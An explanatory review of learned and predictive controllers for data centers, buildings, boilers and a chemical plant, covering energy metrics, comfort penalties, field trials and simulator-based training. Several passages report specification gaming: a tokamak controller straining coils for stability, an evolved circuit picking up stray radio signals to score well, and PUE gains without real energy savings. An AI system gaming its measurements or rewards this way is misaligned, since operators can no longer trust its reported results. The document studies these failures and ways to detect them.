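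Luo and colleagues found many cruder faults in the plants' data, including missing or frozen readings, sudden jumps and physically implausible values. They recalculated some values, dropped others from training, and used what they learned at the first site to write a checklist for the second. During live control, automatic checks caught many faults and filled short gaps with earlier readings. Engineers found other faults only by watching BCOOLER closely, or only after the plant had returned to the incumbent controller. A slow drift of a degree or two is harder to catch, because each reading is plausible and close to the one before.

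### A ratio that improves without saving energy

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total energy to its computing energy, can mislead even when every meter is accurate. *xPUE* (2025), a paper on efficiency measures for cloud computing, points out that PUE assesses only the building, up to the servers' power outlets. The energy used by fans inside the servers therefore counts as computing energy.

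Suppose the servers draw 1,000 kW and everything else draws 300 kW, so PUE is 1,300/1,000 = 1.30. The operator lets the air get warmer. Cooling power falls by 30 kW, but the servers' fans speed up and draw 30 kW more. The site still uses 1,300 kW, yet PUE falls to 1,300/1,030 = 1.26. If the fans drew 40 kW more, the site would use 10 kW more than before and PUE would still fall to 1.26. Even if cooling power didn't change, an extra 30 kW of fan power would lower PUE to 1.29.

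ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* warns operators about this effect. In its example, an operator raises the air temperature from 79°F to 84°F in a room of densely packed servers. Cooling energy falls by 10%, but the servers use 20% more, mostly for their fans, so total energy rises by 8%, or 80,000 kWh. Those figures fit a site that used 600,000 kWh for computing and 400,000 kWh for cooling, with no other overhead. Its PUE would improve from 1.67 to 1.50.

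That is a worked example, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the equipment. Upsite's *Airflow Management Considerations for a New Data Center*, a vendor's guide, calculates a milder case in which the air warms from 68°F to 104°F. The cooling part of PUE improves from 1.24 to 1.19 while total energy rises by more than 8%. Total energy is lowest at roughly 86–90°F. Power also rises with temperature in water-cooled servers, though more slowly. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) draws on measurements of a server running a machine learning workload. The server's power rose by about 0.28% for each degree Celsius of warmer water. At that rate, water 10°C warmer would add 28 kW to a 1,000 kW load, close to the figure in the first example.

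PUE can also get worse when efficiency improves. Microsoft removed the fans from some servers and used the building's equipment to cool them instead. In Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Eliminates Server Fans, Despite PUE Hit*, Microsoft's Dileep Bhandarkar explains that PUE rose although the site did more computing for the total power it used. *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) notes the same problem with software that reduces the power used for computing. If the servers in the illustration drew 900 kW and the overhead stayed at 300 kW, the site would save 100 kW, but its PUE would rise from 1.30 to 1.33.

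One remedy is a second ratio, sPUE, which *xPUE* describes as the power entering a server divided by the power used by the parts that do the computing, such as processors, memory and disks. Multiplying the two ratios gives total power divided by the power of those parts. If the computing parts draw 900 kW in the fan example, the product is 1.44 before and after the air gets warmer, so the false gain disappears. A simpler remedy is to compare the site's total energy for the same computing work.

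None of these examples involves a learned controller, but one rewarded for lower PUE and allowed to set the air temperature could make the same false gain. Equinix's learned controller adjusts air temperature, and without figures for the servers' fan power, a reader can't tell how much of the PUE improvement in Singapore reflects energy saved. BCOOLER's reward avoids this particular problem because it is based on the plant's energy use rather than a ratio.

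### Cases on record

Few published accounts describe a live energy or industrial controller gaming its measurements. BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint may be an example, depending on which thermometer was right. The clearest live case of a learned controller making a gain in a way its operators rejected comes from a fusion experiment, where the gain was real.

DeepMind (2022) worked with the Swiss Plasma Center on a reinforcement learning controller for a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils hold extremely hot hydrogen plasma away from the walls. The coil voltages need adjusting thousands of times a second. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, described an early version of the controller. It kept the plasma stable partly by using coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The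 physicists were impressed that it worked, but they feared that the machine might eventually break and asked the team not to do it again.

The physicists' request means that the controller failed the approval test, even though the plasma really was stable. The controller lacked a constraint that the physicists had never needed to write down, because no engineer would have used those coils that way. The team removed the coils from the settings available to the controller and retrained it, which was easier than fixing a misleading sensor would have been.

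A plainer example of gaming in physical equipment comes from a laboratory circuit, though it was configured by evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning and was not an industrial controller. Dharna and colleagues recount the 2002 experiment, in which Bird and Layzell wanted the circuit to generate a steady 25 kHz signal. The search found a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough to score well over the two milliseconds measured, so a longer sample might have exposed the fault.

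Other examples exist only in simulation. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a learned controller for the valves that admit chilled water to a hotel's air-conditioning units. Its reward penalizes using more energy than a target but deliberately gives no bonus for using less, because a bonus could reward the controller for keeping a valve shut while the rooms overheated. The comfort penalty has a weight of 0.4 and reaches its maximum when a room is 2°C from its target, so the penalty for discomfort never exceeds 0.4 per step. Any larger bonus for saving energy would outweigh it. The controller has never operated the hotel's valves. It has only computed settings for 104 units, which nobody carried out.

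*Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* (2021) simulates a home whose controller learns to set temperature and humidity. In some versions, the simulated resident began switching activities more often and spent longer adjusting the settings. The resident was also a learned program, so the result shows a possible side effect but is weak evidence about how people would behave.

Few cases of gaming have been reported in live systems, partly because few controllers have been deployed. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite Wang and Hong's earlier finding, from a review, that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had applied it in a real building. Gaming is also hard to notice because it looks like success in the results. The strict limits on these controllers' settings may well have prevented some gaming, but we can't tell how much from the small number of reported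 cases.

### Checking with a separate instrument

Ali and colleagues' rule for the hotel system is to verify its results with an instrument that the system cannot touch. A controller that searches thousands of actions for the best score will tend to find ones that score well because of sensor errors. Errors in a thermometer or meter that plays no part in the controller's decisions or training do not affect which actions it chooses. A separate thermometer on the supply pipe could have provided this check at BCOOLER's sites, as the oscilloscope did for the radio circuit.

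Ali and colleagues estimate energy savings with a separate statistical model. The model is trained on days under the existing controls and uses the weather to predict how much energy the hotel would have used without the learned controller. The saving is the difference between that prediction and the meter reading. The model uses no signals from the learned controller, so the controller cannot improve its result by influencing the prediction.

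This method depends on a working meter and a stable building. At the hotel where the controller was running silently, the energy meter was awaiting repair, so the team could not yet calculate an energy result. At a second hotel, they tested the statistical model on periods under the existing controls, when the true saving was zero. Its total for one 46-day period was within 0.07% of the actual figure, but in a 43-day check its bias was nearly 8%, above the team's limit of 5%, because the hotel had begun using more energy in similar weather. An error that large could hide a saving as big as BCOOLER's 9%, or make one appear where there was none.

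## Comfort as a limit or as a price in occupied buildings

BCOOLER's plants supplied cold water, so their managers could express comfort as limits on that water. A controller that heats or cools rooms directly has to account for the comfort of the people in them, which its designers can treat as a limit or as a price. With a limit, they set a range of acceptable temperatures, and the controller uses as little energy as it can while staying within that range. With a price, they add a penalty to the energy bill for every degree outside the range, and the controller minimizes the total.

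Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, write out both versions. Let *e*ₖ be the energy used in step *k*, *T*ₖ the room temperature, and *L* and *U* the lower and upper ends of the range. The violation in that step is

*c*ₖ = max(0, *L* − *T*ₖ) + max(0, *T*ₖ − *U*)

If comfort is a limit, the controller minimizes Σ *e*ₖ subject to *c*ₖ = 0 at every step. If comfort has a price, it minimizes Σ (*e*ₖ + *w* *c*ₖ), where the weight *w* is the price of one degree of violation. A reinforcement learner's reward is then −(*e*ₖ + *w* *c*ₖ). Engineers add up violations in Kelvin-hours, so one hour two degrees too cold counts the same as two hours one degree too cold.

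A strict limit on room temperature can be impossible to meet. If someone opens a window and the room falls to 18°C, no setting will bring it back to 20°C at once, and a program that searches for a plan without violations will find none. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, report that designers of predictive controllers often penalize room temperatures outside the limit for this reason, instead of forbidding them, while most keep strict limits on the equipment.

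### When it is cheaper not to heat

As an example, a small house loses 0.3 kW of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. In mild weather, its heat pump delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity, so each degree takes 0.1 kWh of electricity an hour, which costs 1.5 cents at 15 cents per kWh. In severe cold, the heat pump delivers only two units, and each degree costs 2.25 cents an hour. The lower limit on indoor temperature is 20°C. The example ignores sunshine, body heat and heat stored in the walls.

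| Outdoor temperature | Penalty per degree-hour | Hourly cost of heating to 20°C | Hourly penalty for not heating | Cheapest indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 1 cent | 22.5 cents | 15 cents | 5°C |
| 5°C | 2 cents | 22.5 cents | 30 cents | 20°C |
| −10°C | 2 cents | 67.5 cents | 60 cents | −10°C |
| −10°C | 3 cents | 67.5 cents | 90 cents | 20°C |

Each degree costs the same and avoids the same penalty, so the controller heats the house either to the limit or not at all. With a penalty of 2 cents, it keeps the house at 20°C on the mild day but leaves it unheated on the cold one.

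Many designers square the shortfall, which makes large shortfalls disproportionately expensive. With a penalty of 1 cent times the square of the shortfall, the total cost is lowest at 0.75 degrees below the limit on the mild day and about 1.1 degrees below it on the cold day. The house no longer freezes, but it always stays slightly below the limit.

Liebeskind and colleagues found a similar switch in a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels with floor heating. They tested model predictive control and two reinforcement learning methods, each at twelve comfort weights from 0.02 to 2 (in scaled units, not cents). At low weights, the best plan was not to heat, which left the house an average of about seven degrees outside the comfort range over 14 days (2,390 kelvin-hours of violation). Energy use and comfort changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. At the largest weight, the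 three methods differed in energy use by at most 2%, but the learned controllers left about twice as much discomfort as the predictive one.

Replacing the discomfort penalty with a strict limit mattered more than the choice of method. Compared with the largest penalty weight, the limit raised energy use by 7% for predictive control and by about 30% for the learning controllers. The controllers still broke the limit by 4 to 13 kelvin-hours, compared with 59 for the house's simple existing controller. Some simulated fortnights started outside the comfort range, so no controller could have avoided every violation. To enforce the limit for the learning controllers, the training program raised the penalty weight for as long as violations remained, and in every run the weight reached the researchers' cap of 100. For these controllers, the strict limit therefore became a very large penalty, and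 the energy used to meet it depended on the cap.

Researchers rarely have a principled way to choose the weight. Togashi's review of 79 studies, cited by Liebeskind and colleagues, found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. A reported energy saving is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much discomfort the controller allowed and how a different weight would have changed both.

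### A budget for discomfort

A resident can't easily say what a degree of cold is worth in cents but may be able to say how much cold is tolerable. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let the user set an average allowance of discomfort before the controller starts. The controller keeps a running balance:

*η*(*t*) = *η*(*t* − 1) + *K*(*α* − *v*(*t*))

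Here *α* is the allowance for each 15-minute step, *v*(*t*) is the actual violation, both in Kelvin-hours, and *K* is a fixed constant. While the balance is at or below zero, the controller aims for a range narrower than the user's, with a margin based on past forecast errors. As the balance grows, the controller widens the range up to a maximum, which lets it save energy.

An allowance of 0.03 Kelvin-hours per step corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.12°C. One hour at 1°C too cold uses up the allowance for about 33 steps, or a little over eight hours.

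Shi and Jones tested the method in an occupied Swiss house in the spring of 2026, in three runs of six days each. With allowances of 0.015 and 0.030, violations averaged 0.0145 and 0.0278. In the third run, with an allowance of 0.050, they averaged only 0.0284 because the weather was so mild that the house stayed fairly warm with the heating almost off. Shi and Jones also ran an ordinary predictive controller with penalty weights of 50, 5 and 1, for two days each. The violations were 0.0057, 0.0155 and 0.0537, which a resident could not have predicted from the weights.

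Residents' comfort influenced the trial mainly through the choice of limits. After talking with residents, the researchers lowered the minimum from 21.5°C to as little as 19.5°C in strong sunshine and used their feedback to calibrate a combined measure of air and floor temperature. The researchers reported violations of those limits.

They do not include an energy saving, because the weather differed too much between runs. The house used 97 kWh of heat a day under its usual controls in February and 27 kWh under the loosest budget in April, but April was 4.5°C warmer and much sunnier.

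A budget has the weakness, which a strict limit lacks, that surplus from a mild week carries over and can allow many slightly cold hours later. In the Swiss house, the controller could widen the temperature range by at most half a degree, which was meant to keep those hours from becoming very cold.

### Two controllers in one house

The most informative home trial of reinforcement learning used a penalty for discomfort and a separate hard minimum temperature. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) tested each method for about a month in the same occupied house, a detached 1920s building in Indiana with an electric heat pump. Both controllers chose a new thermostat setpoint every hour. The residents wanted 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20°C for the rest of the day.

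Predictive control ran in February and March 2023, interleaved with ordinary thermostat operation, and reinforcement learning ran in January and February 2025. The researchers compared 23 days of data from each controller with 65 days of ordinary operation in the winter of 2022–23. They corrected for outdoor temperature, but changes in the house or the residents' habits over two years could still have affected the result for reinforcement learning.

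The learned controller began by imitating the existing one. A program used a month of records to fit a simple thermal model of the house and the weights of its planning objective, so that the resulting plans reproduced the old controller's actions and the temperatures that followed. Each night, it adjusted the model to fit the new measurements and the weights to improve a reward that combined energy, peak power and discomfort. As at BCOOLER's sites, the settings in the records had hardly varied, so the program could learn little from them, and after a month the model still implied that sunshine cooled the house.

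The house became quite cold on the first day, even though imitation was supposed to provide a safe start. The learned weight on temperature started near zero, and updates every two hours raised it quickly. A resident filed a discomfort report on the second day.

A fixed rule also stopped either controller from choosing a setpoint below 17°C. This action constraint ruled out dangerously low settings but did not prevent discomfort. Two more reports of discomfort came in mid-February, when both the setpoint and the room temperature were 18°C. The residents had said they preferred 18°C at those times, so their schedule of preferences did not fully describe what they found comfortable.

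| | Ordinary thermostat | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving, corrected for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saving, also corrected for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Average share of people predicted to be dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The second row excludes the energy saved by keeping the house cooler. This adjustment removes more than half of reinforcement learning's saving and reverses the ranking of the two methods, though the difference between them is not statistically significant before or after this adjustment. The last row comes from a standard formula, which here depended only on indoor temperature. Practitioners usually accept values up to 10%.

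Mulayim and colleagues attribute the colder house partly to the learner's price for discomfort, which was fixed at $3 per degree-hour. The predictive controller recalculated its price every 12 hours to find the lowest one that would keep predicted dissatisfaction below 10%. But $3 was far more than the cost of the extra heat. By the two controllers' estimates, the house lost between 0.5 and 1 kW of heat per degree, so even with inefficient backup heating, an extra degree cost at most about 15 cents an hour. The likelier problem is that the learner planned each day with its internal weights, which the price influenced only through gradual updates.

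### An office and a test building

In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024), a learned controller improved comfort without saving energy. It adjusted a valve that sent cold water through the ceiling of a 23 m² office in Switzerland, to keep the room between 22°C and 24°C. The trial ran through July and August 2023. After a correction for weather and sunshine, it improved temperature control by 68% compared with the best of three rule-based controllers and used no more energy.

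That figure measures how well the air temperature stayed within the range, not how the occupants felt. In the earlier simulation, the learned controller had cut energy use by 15–50% compared with the rules and reduced temperature violations by 25%, but in the real office it improved only comfort.

*Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* describes three field tests that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran in a commercial building used for research. The first test used conventional controls, the second used Guideline 36, an industry standard for well-designed control rules, and the third used reinforcement learning. Compared with the conventional controls, measured energy for heating, cooling and ventilation fell by 45% under Guideline 36 and by 66% under reinforcement learning. A calibrated model of the building put the annual savings at 42% for Guideline 36 and 54%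 for reinforcement learning.

The reported saving depends heavily on the baseline. On the annual figures, the improved rules achieve more than three-quarters of reinforcement learning's saving without any learning, and reinforcement learning uses about 21% less energy than those rules. The laboratory's summary doesn't give the length of the tests. It also includes no measure of comfort, so it is unclear whether part of the extra saving came from less comfortable rooms, as it did in Indiana.

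### The record across 206 field tests

Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed every peer-reviewed field demonstration they could find of predictive control or reinforcement learning for heating and cooling. They found 104 papers describing 206 tests, 161 in homes, offices, schools and other buildings in use and 45 in laboratories. Only 23 of the tests used reinforcement learning. Mulayim and colleagues report that all published home trials of reinforcement learning before the month-long Indiana trial had lasted 43 days in total.

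According to the review, 71% of the demonstrations used methods that could make their savings estimates unreliable. In the rest, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, with longer tests given more weight. Most of the sample used predictive control, so these averages are weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

A common weakness of these studies is that they control a few rooms and count only those rooms' energy. If a controller lets a conference room cool down, heat flows in from neighbouring rooms, which then need more heating. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, note that only 34 of the 80 papers on commercial buildings controlled a whole building. None of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring rooms.

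For a single controlled room with fairly steady energy prices, the error has a simple form:

overestimate ÷ true saving = *α*₁₂ ÷ *α*₁₀

Here *α*₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the room and the rest of the building, and *α*₁₀ how easily it passes between the room and the outdoors. If heat moves twice as easily through the inner walls as through the outer ones, the reported saving is three times the true one. A room with no outside walls has an *α*₁₀ of zero, so all of its apparent saving is false. In a simulated five-day cold spell, the controlled room's heating bill fell by $1.83, or 18%, but the rest of the building cost $1.21 more to heat. The true saving was therefore $0.62, or about 1.5% of the building's bill.

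Silvestri and colleagues' trial also covered one office in a larger building. Its energy result could be slightly too high or too low, depending on how much heat passed through the inner walls. The Indiana trial didn't have this problem because its controller ran the whole house.

### The case for predictive control, and the cost of models

Many control engineers see little reason to use reinforcement learning if model predictive control performs as well. In Indiana, the two saved similar amounts of energy, and predictive control kept the house more comfortable. In Silvestri and colleagues' simulation, the learned controller used 29% more energy than an idealized predictive controller that regulated temperature about as well. In Liebeskind and colleagues' simulation, predictive control usually had the better trade-off in cold weather, although it received more information about the house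 than the learned controllers.

Predictive control also makes a limit easier to check, because an engineer can read it in the program, compare the forecast with it and decide in advance what should happen when no plan satisfies it. A fixed model also can't learn from bad data. During the Indiana trial, some commands never reached the thermostat, and a learner that records such a command as carried out will misjudge its effect. Mulayim and colleagues recommend confirming each setpoint change before using the data for training. Failures in outside software and sensors interrupted their learner five times, for about seven days in total.

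However, a predictive controller can guarantee only that its forecast satisfies the limit, as with BCOOLER's outcome constraints. In Liebeskind and colleagues' simulation, even the strict controller let the room leave the comfort range.

Supporters of reinforcement learning reply that predictive control requires someone to build and tune a model of each building. *Field demonstration and implementation analysis of model predictive control* (2022), about a trial in an office, lists the expertise required and a lack of good data among the reasons for slow adoption. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing their controllers in another house would take nine engineer-days for predictive control and six for reinforcement learning. Both estimates include four days for sensors and connections. A day of an engineer's time could cost more than $1,000, which they equate to several years of savings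 in a typical home, so neither method is yet cheap enough for ordinary houses. Only 13 of the 104 papers in Khabbazi and colleagues' review report or discuss such costs.

The saving in labour also depends on the kind of reinforcement learning. Most learners in field trials first trained in a simulator, which someone had to build. The controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), for example, trained in a detailed digital copy of a real home before running in the home itself without further training. The Indiana learner needed no simulator because it used the same simple thermal model as the controller it was compared with and fitted it automatically. In that case, the two methods differ mainly in who adjusts the model and how often. Attempts to automate predictive control have had mixed results. When the team reused its model-fitting code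 for cooling in the same house, setup took two days, but the model was not accurate enough to repeat the earlier savings.

### What a safety certificate proves

Another response to the lack of guarantees is to train a policy first and then try to prove that it will respect a limit. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, did this for a policy that sets temperatures in eight simulated houses in Morocco. They certified that if every house starts between 20°C and 26°C, all of them will stay in that range.

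The proof starts from simulated records, each of which contains a situation and the temperatures ten minutes later. If a new situation is close enough to a recorded one, the temperatures that follow should also be close. How close depends on Lipschitz constants, which are upper bounds on how much an output can change for a given change in an input. Multiplying each constant by the size of the gaps in the records gives a buffer *r*, the furthest that an unrecorded outcome could be from a recorded one:

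*r* = 0.372 + 0.277 + 0.332 + 0.016 = 0.997°C

The four terms cover differences in room temperature, the other readings, the policy's response, and disturbances. If every recorded outcome is at least *r* inside the range, no situation near the records can lead outside it within one step. The next situation then also starts inside the range, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. The buffer must also be smaller than 3°C, which is half the width of the range. The certificate's "safety margin" of 2.003°C is the difference between that half-width and the buffer.

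The logic is sound, but its assumptions are hard to satisfy. Ziadi and colleagues calculated a reliable upper bound for the policy's sensitivity. For the building, they used the largest sensitivities they found in the simulated data, and the true ones may be larger. They measured the gaps by the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour, which shows how tightly the records cluster but not whether there is a record near every situation the houses might face. Each situation consists of 84 quantities, and even if each quantity had only two possible values, no simulation could cover all the combinations.

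The theorem also requires recorded temperatures to stay between about 21°C and 25°C, which leaves room for the buffer at both ends. The paper's evidence for this condition is weaker, showing only that temperatures stayed between 20°C and 26°C for a simulated year. Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the quality of its estimates and the conditions they cover. An open window or a failed compressor could fall outside those conditions. The team has not yet tested the policy in a physical building.

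The certified policy also differs from the ones that produced the paper's main results. The policy that saved 27.6% of energy let at least one house leave the range in 37.8% of time steps. A more cautious policy saved 2.4% and let this happen in 15.4% of time steps. To get the certificate, the researchers retrained the cautious policy with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort. With more weight on energy, a policy operates closer to the limits and reacts more sharply to small changes, which both make certification harder.

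## Training in a simulator or on a learned model

Reinforcement learning usually needs more trials than a working plant can provide. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) cites a building controller that needed 500,000 interactions to learn its task. At one decision every 15 minutes, that would take more than 14 years. In a data center, some of the trials would also overheat the servers, because a program that learns from penalties has to make that mistake before it learns to avoid it.

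Many designers therefore train the policy on a substitute for the plant, where mistakes do no damage. The substitute can be a simulator, which engineers build from physics and design data, or a model learned from the plant's records. BCOOLER had no simulator and learned partly from its own live control, but few operators would accept learning from live control in a boiler or a chemical plant. However, every substitute is inaccurate somewhere, and a policy trained on it tends to exploit those inaccuracies.

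### How a policy finds the errors

Suppose a cooling unit has three settings, and a program has learned from 1,000 records how much power each one saves.

| Setting | Records | True saving | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 3 kW | 3 kW |
| B | 390 | 4 kW | 4 kW |
| C | 10 | 1 kW | 6 kW |

The model is wrong only about C. Its average error over the records is 0.05 kW, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy test. But a policy that maximizes the estimated saving chooses C every time. The estimated saving for C is 6 kW, but it actually saves 1 kW, which is 3 kW less than B would have saved.

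The same thing happens when errors are random and average to zero. Suppose each of the three settings actually saves 4 kW, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 kW too high or 2 kW too low. The highest estimate is 6 kW unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. On average, the chosen setting has an estimate of 7/8 × 6 + 1/8 × 2 = 5.5 kW, which is 1.5 kW too high. With ten settings, the average is almost exactly 6 kW, so searching more settings makes the overestimate larger.

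On a live plant, trying C a few times would reveal the mistake. A policy trained only on a simulator or learned model never gets that correction. The error can also spread, because the estimated value of an action includes the value of the situation it leads to. The policy may therefore learn to steer toward situations that the model wrongly rates as good.

### Keeping the policy where the model is reliable

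One remedy, which BCOOLER used for most of its choices, is to lower the estimated reward wherever the model is uncertain. Suppose several models of the cooling unit give estimates with a standard deviation of 0.5 kW for A and B, and 3 kW for C. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the estimated saving from 3 to 2.5 kW for A, from 4 to 3.5 kW for B, and from 6 to 3 kW for C, so the policy picks B. Like BCOOLER's margin, the penalty fails if all the models share the same error. The policy would also avoid C even if C really did save 6 kW.

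*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on coal-fired boilers, compared several methods on simulated robots. In one test, the methods had to teach a one-legged robot to hop using only the records of a half-trained policy. Those records had an average score of 1,022. MBPO, which treats its learned model as accurate, scored 140. MOPO, which adds a penalty for uncertainty to MBPO, scored 892, and DeepThermal's own method scored 1,264.

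A second remedy is to keep the policy close to the actions in the records. In the cooling example, a rule that excludes any setting with less than 5% of the records would exclude C. On the hopping robot, a method of this kind called BCQ scored highest, at 1,752. When the records came from a policy at many stages of its training, and so covered more varied behaviour, BCQ scored 689, while MBPO scored 1,601 and the two methods with penalties scored over 2,000. Staying close to the records is safest when they cover a narrow range of behaviour, but it also makes it hard to do much better than whoever produced them.

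Designers can also shorten the forecasts to limit how much error accumulates. If a model underestimates a room's warming by 0.1°C per step, its forecast is off by 0.5°C after five steps and 5°C after fifty. In the robot tests, DeepThermal's method predicted only one or five steps ahead, starting each time from a recorded situation. Another method, MOReL, ends a forecast once its models' predictions differ too much. However, short forecasts miss delayed consequences.

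Physical laws provide a different kind of check, because they hold outside the range of the records. Wang and colleagues' controller passes each action through a heat balance, which an earlier version of their work, *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, sets out in simplified form:

room temperature = supply air temperature + *k* × server power ÷ airflow

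*k* is a constant that a program can estimate from ordinary, safe operation. Suppose the supply air is at 20°C and the servers warm it by 8°C at full airflow. If the learned policy outputs a setting of half airflow, the air would warm by 16°C and reach 36°C, above the 32°C limit. The check then looks for the smallest change that makes the action safe. If only the airflow can change, the answer is two-thirds of full airflow, which warms the air by 12°C.

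A neural network trained on the same safe records has no examples of a room at 36°C, and Wang and colleagues found that such a network needed unsafe examples to do this job. In simulations, the physics-based controller used 18–26.6% less power than conventional control and broke the temperature limit 94.5–99% less often than a policy trained with penalties. The simple equation assumes evenly mixed air. For rooms with hot spots, the team replaced it with a faster version of a fluid-dynamics simulation, and the simulated saving was 14%.

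### Three hours of exploration on a server floor

The controller for Google's server floor learned its model from three hours of random changes on the real equipment, so Lazic and colleagues had to make the exploration safe. They used past data to choose a safe range for each setting. They also capped the size of each random step, because abrupt changes can wear out hardware.

Three hours were enough because the model was simple. It was linear and assumed that each sensor responded only to nearby cooling units. Similar units shared the same constants, so the program had fewer numbers to learn. At the start, the model predicted that nothing would change.

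The controller then minimized the sum of the squared distances of temperatures and pressures from their targets and of fan speeds and valve openings from their minimums. Only the fans and valves had firm limits, so temperatures and pressures could miss their targets, but doing so increased this sum. The controller replanned every 30 seconds, which gave its forecast errors little time to build up.

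Lazic and colleagues also tested a version that learned without deliberate exploration. For three hours, it always took the action that its current model predicted would be best, within the same kind of safe range. At similar water temperatures and server loads, the resulting model led to costs 18–31% higher than the model trained on random exploration. A likely reason is that the controller soon tries actions its model overrates, which corrects those estimates, but tends not to try actions the model underrates, so those errors remain.

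The learned controller cost 6% less to run than the existing PID controllers when both aimed for the same air temperature at the cooling units, and 9% less when it controlled the temperature in front of the servers directly. The PID controllers were cheaper when the water was cold and the servers were lightly loaded. These figures exclude readings far from the targets and compare about a day of learned control with a week of PID control. Lazic and colleagues say longer experiments are needed to confirm the potential 9% saving, and they report no use of the controller beyond the tests.

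### Advice for coal-fired boilers

DeepThermal's designers could not explore at all, because a bad policy could be disastrous in a coal-fired power station, where a boiler has 70 to 100 main controls. Instead, they trained a neural network as a simulator, using one to two years of records from each station, with readings from more than 700 sensors every 20 to 30 seconds. The network's three linked parts model the process from grinding the coal to burning it and making steam.

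The reward was 0.8 times the combustion efficiency plus 0.2 times the reduction in nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants. A separate estimate gave the expected weighted total of breaches of the limits on power output, internal pressure and temperature, and training had to keep this total below a threshold. Training could therefore in principle accept more breaches of one limit if there were fewer of the others.

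The designers used two filters to stop the policy from exploiting the simulator. The first adds small random changes to a simulated situation and discards the forecast if the result changes a lot. The second estimates how common the situation and action are in the records. If they are rarer than a chosen threshold, it reduces the reward:

reduced reward = reward ÷ (1 + *κ* × shortfall)

The shortfall is the distance below the threshold, and *κ* sets the strength of the penalty. With *κ* = 5 and a shortfall of 0.2, the reward is halved. The formula works only for positive rewards, since dividing a negative reward would make a rare action look better.

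Zhan, Xu and colleagues report that DeepThermal was deployed in four power stations. Its deployment counts as advice, because operators read the recommended settings on a screen and made the changes themselves. In six tests at two of the stations, mostly lasting 1 to 1.5 hours, the largest gain in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points per test. Nitrogen oxides stayed roughly level or fell. The designers estimate that a gain of half a percentage point in a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

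The tests are weak evidence for a saving of that size. Each figure is the largest gain over the efficiency at the start of the test, and the tests had no matching period of normal operation to show how much the boiler's efficiency would have drifted anyway. The designers planned to retrain the policy every few months as equipment aged. They report that the system passed acceptance checks by industry experts but give no results from longer use.

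### A distillation column under direct control

The automation company Yokogawa's controller has the longest record of direct control among these systems. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, it runs a distillation column that separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored. They had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Neither PID control nor more advanced methods had achieved this.

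Yokogawa trained the policy on a simulator of the plant. Training took about 30 learning trials, according to a Yokogawa vice president's article in Chemical Processing, *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. The company's announcements give no formula for the reward but describe its aims as good product quality, a steady level and low energy use. A researcher who helped develop the algorithm attributes the controller's reliability to the process knowledge built into the reward.

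According to Yokogawa (2022), besides using the simulator, engineers checked the policy against past records, including how it would have handled earlier problems, and then against live data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. If engineers found an action hard to explain, they trained the policy further. Once the policy controlled the plant directly, fixed rules limited its actions, the plant's existing alarms and safety interlocks stayed on, and operators could switch the policy off.

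The partners had defined success in advance as at least 30 days of control without operators. The trial ran for 35 days in January and February 2022, until a scheduled shutdown, with no manual takeover and no product below standard. Staff recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that several operators phoned a colleague during the trial to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Control Global reports that by 2026 it had run for more than four years and was still in routine use.

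Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% less steam use than under manual control. According to a footnote, this is 40% of the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, so the saving for the whole column may be smaller. The human operators could not adjust both valves at once, and the comparison does not show how much steam a newer conventional controller would have used.

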